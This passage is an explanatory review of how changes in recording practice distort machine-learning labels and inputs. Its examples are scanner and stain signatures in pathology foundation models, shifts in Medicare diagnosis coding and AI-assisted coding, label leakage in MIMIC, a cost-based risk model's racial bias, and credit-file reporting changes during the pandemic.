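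At each training step, the software picks two of the versions and 900 locations. For each patch in one version, the network has to find the patch from the same location among the 900 in the other. All the candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the signature doesn't help tell them apart, and the network must match the tissue. Training changes only added parameters, which total less than 5% of the size of the original model.

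After fine-tuning, six of the seven models had a PathoROB index between 0.888 and 0.909, and the seventh, Phikon-v2, rose from 0.470 to 0.836. These scores are somewhat inflated because the developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. A separate set of 38 slide classification tasks provides better evidence, and average AUROC on those tasks improved for every model. But on another benchmark, several models' predicted probabilities became less accurate.

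Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues had reported similar gains in July in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Their fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB index across ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows four of these models, with their scores on the older index for comparison.

| Model | De Jong and colleagues' index (balanced at 1) | PathoROB average (balanced at 0.5) | PathoROB average, fine-tuned | Camelyon only | Camelyon only, fine-tuned |
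|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |

Fine-tuning helped the weakest models most, but Phikon's representations still grouped Camelyon images by hospital. The fine-tuning data included nothing from the Camelyon hospitals, so the gains there did not come from memorising those hospitals' signatures.

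All ten models improved their overall ranking on three benchmarks of medical performance after fine-tuning removed the signature, although a few got slightly worse on one of them. Stain normalisation, by contrast, seems to remove medical information. Filiot and colleagues suggest that the signature had been acting as noise for the classifiers built on the models, which is plausible. Their preprint did not describe the fine-tuning method, so other researchers could not check it or apply it to new models. SPECTRA, which came out in November with its code, is easier to build on.

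Developers can use less compute by leaving the foundation model unchanged and training only the classifier on top to ignore the scanner. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) takes this approach, but developers have to repeat the work for every new task.

### Patches that the average hides

A model can have a high PathoROB index even when the hospital dominates its representations of many patches. The index counts a patch only if at least one of its neighbours shares either its biological class or its hospital, but not both. On Camelyon, most patches have neighbours that share both, and only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model. Two models' scores can therefore be based on different patches.

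Grisi and colleagues replaced the count with a margin for each patch. They measure the average distance to the five nearest patches that share its biology but not its hospital, d_bio, and to the five nearest that share its hospital but not its biology, d_hosp. The margin is

(d_hosp − d_bio) / (d_hosp + d_bio).

If a tumour patch is 0.2 away from tumour patches elsewhere and 0.3 away from normal patches at its own hospital, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.2. A negative margin means that the patch is closer to the normal patches at its own hospital, so the hospital affects its representation more than the biology does.

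On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 pathology models had a positive median margin. Virchow2 and CONCH shared the highest median, 0.20, but 13% of Virchow2's patches and 23% of CONCH's had a margin of zero or below. For Hibou-L, 99% of patches did. Each model's worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin, so every model had some patches for which the hospital mattered more.

Models with higher median margins also lost less accuracy when Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis increasingly coincided. The rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.93 across three datasets, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test patches came from new sources. The margin adds little for ranking models, though, because the PathoROB index predicted these losses about as well, and on Camelyon a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital gave almost the same ranking.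 The margin's advantage is that it identifies the patches at risk, so a developer could check, for instance, whether they come disproportionately from a rare cancer.

### One laboratory before and after a change

These comparisons are all between hospitals, so they don't separate the effects of scanner, stain, laboratory protocol and patients. Two results give clues about which of these matters. In Phikon-v2's original representation of Camelyon, three hospitals with the same model of scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own. On PLISM, however, Li and colleagues found that changing the stain moved every model's representations more than changing the scanner did. The stain comparison is less well controlled, because laboratories had to use neighbouring slices of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

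*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used specimens scanned on several machines and found that predictions for the same tissue could vary with the scanner. SPECTRA's developers cite a controlled study in which AUROC stayed largely stable when identical slides were scanned on different machines, but the calibration of the predicted risks shifted. A laboratory that replaced its scanner could therefore see more patients cross a treatment threshold without any drop in AUROC that would reveal the change.

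There is much less evidence from a single laboratory over time. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) graded samples collected between 1998 and 2015. In samples from one Swedish source, agreement with the reference grades was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 in three successive collection periods, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the age of samples had little effect, but the study did not test a known change of stain or scanner. If staff scanned all the old slides on one machine, the scanner did not vary between periods.

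To test the effect of a practice change directly, researchers would need slides from one laboratory, with the date, scanner and staining protocol of each. They could then calculate the robustness index with "before" and "after" in place of two hospitals. Since the patients might also have changed, staff would have to scan some of the same glass slides on both the old and new scanners. Both scans should be made at about the same time because stains fade. *SCORPION* (2025) compared scans of the same 480 tissue samples from five scanners, though not around a dated change. For a new stain, the best available comparison is probably between neighbouring slices of tissue, as in PLISM.

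These steps would show whether the representation changed with the laboratory's practice, but not whether a cancer model used the change. To test this, researchers could train a model on slides from both periods at a laboratory where cancer became more common after the new scanner arrived, perhaps because a cancer clinic had begun to send it samples. They would then give the model scans of the same tissue from the old and new scanners. If the model consistently predicted higher risk from the new scanner's images, and a model trained on data with equal cancer rates in both periods did not, the first model would have learned to treat the new scanner as a sign of cancer.

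Gradual changes in staining are harder to date than the arrival of a new machine. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) recommends that laboratories track the intensity and colour of their stains over time, mainly to catch slides that fall outside a model's safe range. Researchers could also use these records to find when a laboratory's staining changed unintentionally.

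## Diagnoses written for payment

Diagnosis codes, unlike the marks a scanner leaves on an image, are written deliberately, often to get paid. During a hospital stay, clinicians examine and treat the patient and write notes on what they found. Medical coders then read the notes and assign the standard codes that go on the insurance claim, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Staff can revise the codes, and the list becomes final only after the patient has left.

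An illness can be left off the claim at any of these steps. Suppose a woman with pneumonia also has diabetes, mild kidney disease and obesity. Her doctor never mentions her weight in the notes, so the coder can't code it, and the coder skips the kidney disease because it doesn't affect the payment. Her claim lists two of her four conditions. If a new rule pays extra for the other two, the claim for an identical patient next year may list all four, and both claims could be honest. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, uses "coding intensity" for the degree to which codes document a person's conditions.

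### Fifteen more spaces on the claim

On 1 January 2011, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, raised the number of secondary diagnoses (any besides the main reason for the stay) it accepted on a hospital claim from 9 to 24. This changed coding intensity overnight. A claim for a patient with 14 secondary diagnoses would have left out five before that date and none afterwards. The codes themselves did not change, as they did in the 2015 switch to ICD-10.

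Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues used this rule change as a natural experiment in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (2019). For 48 million discharges from 2008 to 2015, they sorted the secondary diagnoses into broad condition categories and counted each patient's categories. They then fitted one smooth curve to the counts before the change and another to the counts after it. Patients discharged in the first days of January should be about as ill as those discharged in the last days of December, so a gap between the curves on 1 January measures the effect of the rule. The count jumped by 0.35 from a base of 1.89, or 18.4%. The patients' average age, which the rule could not have affected, did not jump.

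The extra codes seem to have described patients slightly better. Adding the condition categories to a prediction of unplanned readmission within 30 days raised the AUROC by 0.038 before the change and 0.047 after it. But if a model had learned to treat each extra condition in the 2010 claims as a sign of severity, it would probably have overestimated how ill patients were in 2011.

The jump accounts for little more than a third of the rise from 1.70 categories per patient in 2008 to 2.67 in 2015. Incentives may explain some of the rest. Medicare had begun to penalise hospitals for excess readmissions after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and it adjusted for how ill the patients were according to their records. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, the count rose by 0.195 for patients with these three illnesses and fell very slightly for everyone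 else.

Medicare used to pay nursing facilities mainly by the minutes of therapy they gave. In October 2019, it began to pay them according to patients' characteristics, including their diagnoses. *Too Sick to be True?* (Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.9 million cases in which a patient moved from a hospital to a nursing facility within three days. The new rule did not apply to hospitals, so each patient's hospital claim showed how a provider without the new incentive had coded the same person a few days earlier. After the change, the average number of diagnoses on the facilities' claims rose by 0.83, or 7.1%, relative to the hospital claims. The probability that a facility recorded obesity rose by 7.3 percentage points.

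The facilities began to record more diagnoses after Medicare finalised the rule in October 2018, a year before it changed any payments. A researcher who dated the change in practice from the first new payments would put a year of altered records in the "before" group. The 0.83 figure needs some caution because the hospital and facility counts were not quite moving in parallel beforehand. Claims also cannot show whether the facilities were exaggerating or had started to record real conditions they had previously left out.

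### Two children's hospitals and seven blood tests

Blood tests can be used to check whether diagnosis codes match illness for conditions such as high potassium or a low platelet count, because the results don't depend on coders. A comparison of the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto with Stanford's children's hospital in California covered seven such conditions in about 84,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022. Patients at the two hospitals were similar in age, sex and death rate.

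The odds that an admission had the relevant diagnosis code were higher at Stanford than at SickKids for all seven conditions. The difference ranged from 2.2-fold, for a shortage of one type of white blood cell, to 18.4-fold, for high potassium. The test results differed much less, so they could not explain the gap in the codes, though SickKids ran fewer tests per day and would have missed some abnormal results. National differences in coding may have contributed, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of payment.

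The codes also missed most cases, appearing on average in only about 20% of the admissions in which a blood test had shown the condition. They rarely appeared when the test had not shown it. Wards with more abnormal results tended to have more of the matching codes at Stanford (correlations from 0.51 to 0.87), but this relation was weak or absent at SickKids (0.01 to 0.36). A model trained at SickKids to predict a diagnosis code could therefore learn which wards record the code.

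Two hospitals may assign the same diagnosis code on different grounds. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from CLAI, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, contrasts a dementia code based on brain scans and specialist assessment with the same code from a rushed emergency visit. The group proposes correcting a model's predictions according to how reliable each patient's codes look, but has tested this only on synthetic records.

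This evidence about codes gives good reason to expect errors in models trained on them, but none of these studies showed that a change in coding had made a clinical model's predictions wrong. The closest example is the formula Medicare uses to pay private insurers.

### A formula trained on one practice and used on another

More than half of eligible Medicare beneficiaries now choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private plan provides their coverage. Medicare pays the plan a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score from a model that predicts the member's medical spending. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, fits the model to people in traditional Medicare, where doctors need to record only enough diagnosis codes to support the services they bill for. CMS then applies the model to Medicare Advantage, where plans earn more for each additional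 condition that counts toward the score.

The formula assigns points for age, sex and each recorded condition, and the points are converted into a score:

risk score = (total points / normalisation factor) × (1 − 0.059).

The normalisation factor keeps the average score in traditional Medicare at 1 as its population and coding change. The 5.9% cut is the legal minimum correction for heavier coding in Medicare Advantage. In KFF's example, a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure has 1.034 points. After dividing by the 2026 factor of 1.067 and applying the cut, his score is 0.912, so a plan that gets $12,000 a year for an average member gets $10,943 for him. If the plan then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, he gains 0.186 points and the payment rises to $12,911, although his health has not changed.

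MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that coding made private plan members' risk scores about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. It projects a gap of about 10% for 2026, of which about 4% will remain after Medicare's cut to the scores, at a cost of $22 billion. The formula has a demonstrated error, in that it overpredicts spending when plans code more heavily than the doctors whose records it was fitted to. The size of that error is less certain, because nobody can observe how the same members would have been coded in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes a larger sum, $57 billion, to the tendency of people who cost less than their scores predict to join private plans.

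CMS phased in the current version of the formula, V28, between 2024 and 2026, mainly to make payments less sensitive to these differences in coding. V28 uses newer data and removes or narrows some conditions that private plans record more often than traditional Medicare does. Vascular disease, for example, now counts in far fewer cases. MedPAC estimates that the new version reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. However, narrowing a condition may also discard real information about cost.

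CMS proposed to refit the formula for 2027 to diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, but it kept V28. CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) explains that insurers needed more time to adjust to the last revision. CMS will, however, stop counting diagnoses that a plan found by reviewing records and did not link to a particular visit, except for members who have just changed insurers. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) reports that about 85% of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews submitted in 2023 matched no recorded visit. CMS expects the new rule to lower payments by 1.53% and the underlying trend in coding to raise risk scores by 2.50% in the same year.

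CMS considers the 5.9% cut sufficient, while MedPAC's estimates imply that it is too small. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025), from the insurers' trade association, treated an earlier decision to keep the cut at the legal minimum as evidence against MedPAC. That argument is weak because keeping a legal minimum does not measure coding intensity. The estimates are fairly close. CMS staff calculated that if V28 had applied in 2022, an excess of 1.5% to 2.0% would have remained after the cut. KFF points out that this is compatible with MedPAC's 4% for 2026 because coding intensity tends to grow every year.

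No single percentage can correct the formula for every plan. In 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than the standard cut.

### AI scribes and the argument over upcoding

AI tools have begun to take over the steps between a patient's visit and the insurance claim. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and coding software reads the record and suggests or assigns codes. GAO cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. Insurers say the tools are driving up coding intensity, and hospitals deny it.

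The insurers' main evidence is *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Blue Cross and Blue Shield hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The clearest example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. At hospitals where use of this code grew by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%, and judged that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

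This is fairly strong evidence that the code came to mean something different at some hospitals. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because the analysis did not compare hospitals that used the tools with hospitals that didn't, and the link rests on timing. The analysis also selected these hospitals for fast growth in their use of the code, so a steep rise there was guaranteed. They had started at about half the rate of the others, so some may have been catching up. BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, estimates that about $2.3 billion in spending nationally "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

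Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points at all six, according to HLTH (2026). AI scribes were not yet common for much of that period, so they can't explain the whole rise. One of the firm's researchers told TechTarget that doctors had probably been under-coding their visits before.

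A study at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not. The adopters billed 5.8% more units of work per week but saw 2.8% more patients, so they billed about 3% more per visit. That increase could come from fuller notes, heavier coding, longer visits, or differences between the physicians who chose the tools and those who didn't.

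*Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Hospital Association, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It attributes the rise to an older and sicker population, the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, and changes in coding guidelines. It also stresses that hospitals have legal duties to code accurately. As evidence that patients are sicker, it cites a rise of about 5% in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index is an average of payment weights that depend on the recorded diagnoses, so heavier coding would raise it too.

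Both sides have money at stake. Hospitals generally earn more for an admission coded as complex, and insurers pay the difference. In Medicare Advantage, insurers gain from extra diagnoses, and AHA accuses them of wanting members who look sick to Medicare but healthy when a hospital sends the bill. GAO, which has no such stake, concludes that the effect on spending is uncertain and that few independent studies have checked the tools' accuracy.

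Whichever side is right, the same code means different things before and after a hospital adopts the tools, which is a problem for a developer who trains a model on these records. If the tools find real cases that doctors used to leave out, the older labels are incomplete. If they add doubtful cases, the newer labels are inflated. So far, the dispute has produced evidence about bills and codes but no test of a clinical model trained on them.

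### Codes from after the outcome

An accurate code can also mislead a model if it was written too late. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 180,640 patients in MIMIC to train three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record.

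The codes came from the same admission as the death, and some of the strongest predictors were cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. If a patient arrives with stomach pain and dies a week later of septic shock, the final list includes both conditions, but only the stomach pain is known on the first day. Testing on later admissions would not expose the problem, because the hospital also finalised those patients' codes after discharge.

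One of the models gave surprising weight to the code for a scratch on the surface of the eye, which ranked 17th among its inputs. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor injuries when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. If so, the model had learned something about when clinicians record minor injuries.

The researchers also reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies based on MIMIC. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, even though the database's documentation says these codes are assigned after discharge. The review did not measure how much the codes contributed to each model's performance. Some codes do little harm, such as those for diabetes or other chronic illnesses that doctors already knew about from earlier visits. But other codes can greatly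 inflate measured performance, as backdated diagnoses did in the *EHR2Trace* experiment.

### Spending in place of illness

A practice can mislead a model even when the practice stays the same. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex medical needs. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

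Sicker patients usually cost more, but costs also depend on how much care people receive. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

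The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Testing it against recorded costs would have revealed little wrong, whether the data were split randomly or by date, because the gap in spending existed every year. Obermeyer and colleagues found the error by comparing the scores with other measures of health. They counted chronic illnesses, but the counts came from diagnosis codes and so also depended on access to care. They also used measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, which were worse among Black patients than among white patients with the same score.

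The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to train a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. With that version, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at the same score was 84% smaller.

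## Credit files after changes in reporting rules

Like the model that used spending in place of illness, credit scoring learns from a label that depends on how institutions behave. US credit bureaus, such as Equifax, collect reports from lenders and keep a file on each borrower. For every account, the file shows the balance, the credit limit or original loan amount, and a payment status, either "current" or some number of days late. It also lists bankruptcies, debts sent to collection agencies and recent applications for credit.

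A credit file is only as complete as the reports lenders send. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), which draws on a sample of Equifax files, shows US mortgage debt falling by $74 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that fall came from a gap in reporting while mortgages moved between the companies that collect payments. Without the gap, the total would have stayed flat.

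### What counts as default, and who gets the chance

The Equifax Risk Score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months. To train such a model, a developer takes credit files from one date and labels each borrower 1 if their file shows a payment 90 days late during the following two years, and 0 otherwise. Lenders' reports supply both this label and the model's inputs, such as past late payments and current balances, so one reporting rule can change both.

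The 90-day limit is a convention. In *Comment*, a reply to a paper by the statistician David Hand, the credit-scoring practitioner Gayler (2006) repeats Hand's point that four months might serve as well as three if the economy changed. Gayler adds that default depends on how the lender later manages the loan, as well as on the borrower.

Lenders also see repayment only from people they lend to. Suppose 1,000 applicants have been in their jobs for less than a year, and 30% of them would default. The lender refuses all but 100, whom a branch manager knows to have savings, and 8% of those default. The lender also accepts 1,000 applicants who have been in their jobs longer, and 10% of them default. If the data don't mention savings, a model trained on these loans learns to rate applicants with less time in their jobs as slightly safer.

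The manager's check kept defaults low among these applicants, just as intensive care kept deaths low among the asthma patients, and the model mistakes the result for low risk. A lender that trusted the model and dropped the check would soon see far more defaults. Reject inference methods try to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, but they have to rely on assumptions because those applicants have no repayments to observe. Employers similarly lack data on how the applicants they turn down would have performed.

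### Missed payments reported as current

In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law. The Act let homeowners with federally backed mortgages enter forbearance, a pause in payments, for up to a year without penalty. The government automatically paused payments on the student loans it held. Lenders can normally report a loan in forbearance as past due, but the Act required them to report it as current if it had been current when the pause began.

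If a homeowner stopped paying in April 2020, the file would normally show the mortgage as 30 days late, then 60, then 90. The score would drop, and a developer who later used the file for training would label the homeowner as having defaulted. Under the Act, the file listed the mortgage as "current" every month, just like the file of a neighbour who had paid. The score could rise as any older late payments aged, and the training label would be 0, for no default.

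Credit scores rose in 2020, even though unemployment reached 14.8% in April, and the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620) began to fall faster. In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (2021), Goodman, Li and other economists at the Federal Reserve Board attribute this faster fall largely to forbearance. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, recorded delinquency fell for every type of debt. It fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two types for which the law required forbearance. For car loans and credit cards, where lenders offered forbearance voluntarily, some of the improvement faded later in the year as some of those programmes lapsed.

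Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in the Boston Fed paper *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, reached a different conclusion. They followed households instead of individuals, and found that the average score rose by seven points, from about 712, between March and September 2020. The increase was 16 points at the 5th percentile and close to zero at the 95th. They argue that scores rose mainly because credit card utilisation, the share of the card limit that a household has borrowed, fell. A drop of ten percentage points in utilisation was associated with a rise of about nine points in the score. They estimate that the fall in utilisation accounts for roughly 30% of the second-quarter rise among the tenth of households with the lowest scores and 40% to 45% among the rest.

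To measure the effect of forbearance, they had to find people who were not paying although their files said "current". They looked for mortgages reported as current whose balance had not fallen for three months. By September, 5.2% of households with a single mortgage were in this group, but these made up less than 2% of all households. Missing a first quarter of payments had cost a household about 13.7 points in 2019 if it had no other late debts. In 2020, it cost 0.9 points. The Act had therefore shielded these households almost completely, but there were too few of them to move the average much. Without the shield, by this calculation, the average rise from March to June would have been

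4.4 − 0.02 × 13 = 4.14 points.

But the 13-point penalty looks low. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that before the pandemic a newly reported 90-day delinquency on a student loan lowered scores by 87 points for subprime borrowers and 171 points for those with scores of 760 or more. Mortgages may differ from student loans, and averaging the two highest scores in a household reduces the effect of one person's drop. Some households whose balance stayed flat for a quarter in 2019 may also have been paying. If the true penalty were 87 points, the shield would account for up to 1.7 of the 4.4 points.

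The larger gap in the Boston analysis is that it leaves out student loans, because the government had suspended payments on all the student loans it owned. The pause also turned late student loans into current ones. Among borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default in 2019, the median score rose from 501 to 575 in a year, according to Liberty Street Economics. That is still well below 620, so most of these borrowers probably remained subprime, but those who started closer to 620 could have crossed it.

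The Board note also examines the number of subprime borrowers, while the Boston paper examines the average score. If somebody's score rises from 610 to 625, the subprime count drops by one but the national average barely moves. Forbearance could therefore matter more for the subprime count than for the average. The Board note separates types of debt and the timing of changes, but it can't distinguish borrowers who paid from those who didn't, since both appear as current. The Boston paper can make that distinction for mortgages and car loans. Its evidence that card debt mattered for the average is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a large role for forbearance among the lowest scores.

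The difference matters for a model trained on these files. A household that used its relief payment to clear a card balance really did owe less, even if only temporarily, but one with six unpaid mortgage instalments and a "current" status had a false record. Lenders seem to have been wary of the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that the success rate of credit applications from the bottom quarter fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low. The people who did get loans in 2020 had therefore passed a stricter check than usual, which would make that year's borrowers look safer in later training data.

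### Student-loan delinquency vanishes and returns

Student loans show the effect of reporting more clearly because the rules changed several times and other records show who was behind on payments.

| When | Change | What credit files showed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The government pauses payments and marks delinquent loans as current, but not loans already in default | Delinquency falls, but the defaults remain on file |
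| Late 2022 | The Fresh Start programme marks defaulted loans as current too | Delinquency is below 1% of balances by the end of the pause, and the median score of borrowers in default in 2019 rises from 564 to 608 within a year |
| October 2023 | Payments fall due again, but nobody reports missed ones for a year | Delinquency stays below 1% |
| Early 2025 | Missed payments appear on credit reports again | Delinquency rises to nearly 8% in one quarter |

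Liberty Street Economics used government loan records to estimate a "shadow delinquency rate" for the period when credit files showed less than 1% of student debt as delinquent. By September 2024, borrowers were more than 30 days late on 15.6% of student debt, compared with about 14% throughout 2019. The files count only debts at least 90 days late, which explains some of the gap, but most of it must come from the reporting rule. Borrowers had returned to roughly their 2019 rate of late payment more than three months before their files showed it.

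Credit scores fell sharply when student loan delinquencies returned to credit files. Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) reports that more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points. Those who had scored above 720 lost an average of 177 points. Some of the borrowers who had looked safest to lenders relying on these scores became subprime within one quarter.

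The change in reporting rules still affects the latest figures. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late at the end of September 2026, up from 9.4% a year earlier, while the rate at which balances newly became seriously delinquent fell from 14.26% to 7.72%. That fall overstates any improvement, because the rate adds up four quarters and only the earlier figure includes the first quarter of 2025, when people who had already stopped paying all appeared in the files together. New York Fed figures put the same rate at 0.70% for the end of 2024 and 16.19% for the end of 2025, and both extremes depend heavily on when missed payments were reported.

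In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of all household debt was in some form of trouble. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*, describes this level as consistent with conditions before the pandemic.

Defaults arrived later because a federal student loan enters default only after 270 days of missed payments. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). By June, more than 9.3 million were in default, according to government data cited in Blake's *Student loan delinquency is hitting older borrowers hardest* (2026). Credit files miss many older defaults because defaulted loans drop off after seven years. In early 2025, the files showed defaulted loans for only about 1.7 million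 of the 5.3 million borrowers in default.

The pause may also have changed the apparent profile of a defaulter. The new defaulters were 38.9 years old on average, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. Someone who would have defaulted in 2021 might have defaulted in 2025 instead, four years older, so a model could learn that age raises risk when the default had only been delayed. According to Liberty Street Economics, this explains only part of the change, because the increase was especially clear among borrowers over 50 and the age curve had changed shape as well as position.

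### Court judgments leave the files

A different change in credit files had little effect. The files used to include civil judgments, which record that a court has ordered someone to pay a debt, and tax liens, which are government claims on the property of people who owe tax. Some of these records had ended up in the wrong person's file. After a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general, the three national credit bureaus agreed to keep only judgments and liens that had enough personal details to identify the person and were refreshed at least every 90 days. The bureaus removed every civil judgment and about half the tax liens in July 2017, and the remaining liens by April 2018.

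Clarkberg and Kambara (2018) examined the first stage in *Public Records*, a study for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, using a sample of about five million files. Only 6% of people had a judgment or lien, and their average score was 577, which was 119 points below everyone else's. Removing the records typically either left a score unchanged or changed it by about 15 points. Three quarters of those affected stayed in the same score band. About 17% moved up a band, compared with 13% in a typical earlier quarter.

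*Public records, credit scores, and credit performance* (Brennecke, Clarkberg and Kambara, 2019) tested whether the scores had become worse at predicting repayment. It compared people who had a judgment or lien in June 2017 with people who did not, over nine-month periods starting in July 2016 (before the removals), July 2017 (after the first stage) and July 2018 (after the second). Within each score band, it measured how many people with loans in good standing fell 90 days behind.

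If judgments had carried information found nowhere else in the file, removing them would have placed risky people among safer ones with the same score, and the gap in delinquency between the two groups within a score band should have widened. The gap stayed fairly constant, both for all loans and for new ones. However, the bands were broad and the periods much shorter than the usual 24 months, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

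The most likely reason is that the rest of the file already showed these people's credit problems. About 89% of people with a judgment or lien also had a delinquency of at least 90 days on record, compared with 34% of other people. Deleting records attached to the wrong person may also have made some scores more accurate, offsetting information lost elsewhere. Finally, the removals didn't change the label, which is the later payment status that a model learns to predict, because lenders kept reporting late payments as before. The CARES Act, by contrast, changed both the label and the payment history that goes into a score.

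Even a change this mild could mislead a developer who used data from the months between the two stages. State tax liens fell most in Maine and least in Oklahoma, so having no lien on file meant different things in the two states.

### Models built on shifting records

Credit modellers have known about such changes since at least 2006, when Gayler warned that lenders "may change their systems and procedures at any time". The oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and the model may then stay in use for another three years or more. On that schedule, a model launched in early 2024 would have trained on files from 2021 to 2023, when no new missed payments on federal student loans appeared, and would still be in use in 2026, after millions of defaults.

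Practitioners respond by preferring simple models. Gayler describes fitting a linear model first and then using a decision tree only on the errors it leaves, so that most of the prediction depends on relationships that tend to last. This protects against fragile patterns that a flexible model might pick up, but not against false labels, because a simple model will also learn from accounts falsely labeled "current".

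After the pandemic, most lenders either left 2020 and 2021 out of their training data or included those years unadjusted. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, proposes a way to include them with an adjustment. Breeden, who works for the modelling firm Deep Future Analytics, first splits the risk of default into three parts:

log odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t).

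Here a is the loan's age, v is the date the lender granted it and t is the calendar date. F describes how risk changes as loans mature, and G describes the quality of the loans granted in each period. H captures whatever affected all loans at a given time, including the economy, government aid and forbearance. Because a = t − v, the data don't determine whether a steady long-run trend belongs to F, G or H. Breeden resolves this by assuming that H has no trend.

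The second step fits the credit score itself, with F and H held fixed:

log odds for loan i = F(a) + H(t) + Σ c_j s_ij.

The s_ij are facts known when the borrower applied, such as the size of the loan relative to the house price, and the c_j are their weights. If H is −0.7 in some month, every borrower's odds of default are half their usual level. The model can then fit the low number of defaults without treating the borrowers as unusually reliable.

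Breeden tested this on 30-year mortgages from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies, counting a loan as in default once it was 60 days late. Breeden trained each model on one two-year period, tested it on the others, and measured accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1. The adjustment made little difference in most periods, but for 2020–2021 it raised the Gini by an average of 0.28, equivalent to 0.14 in AUROC.

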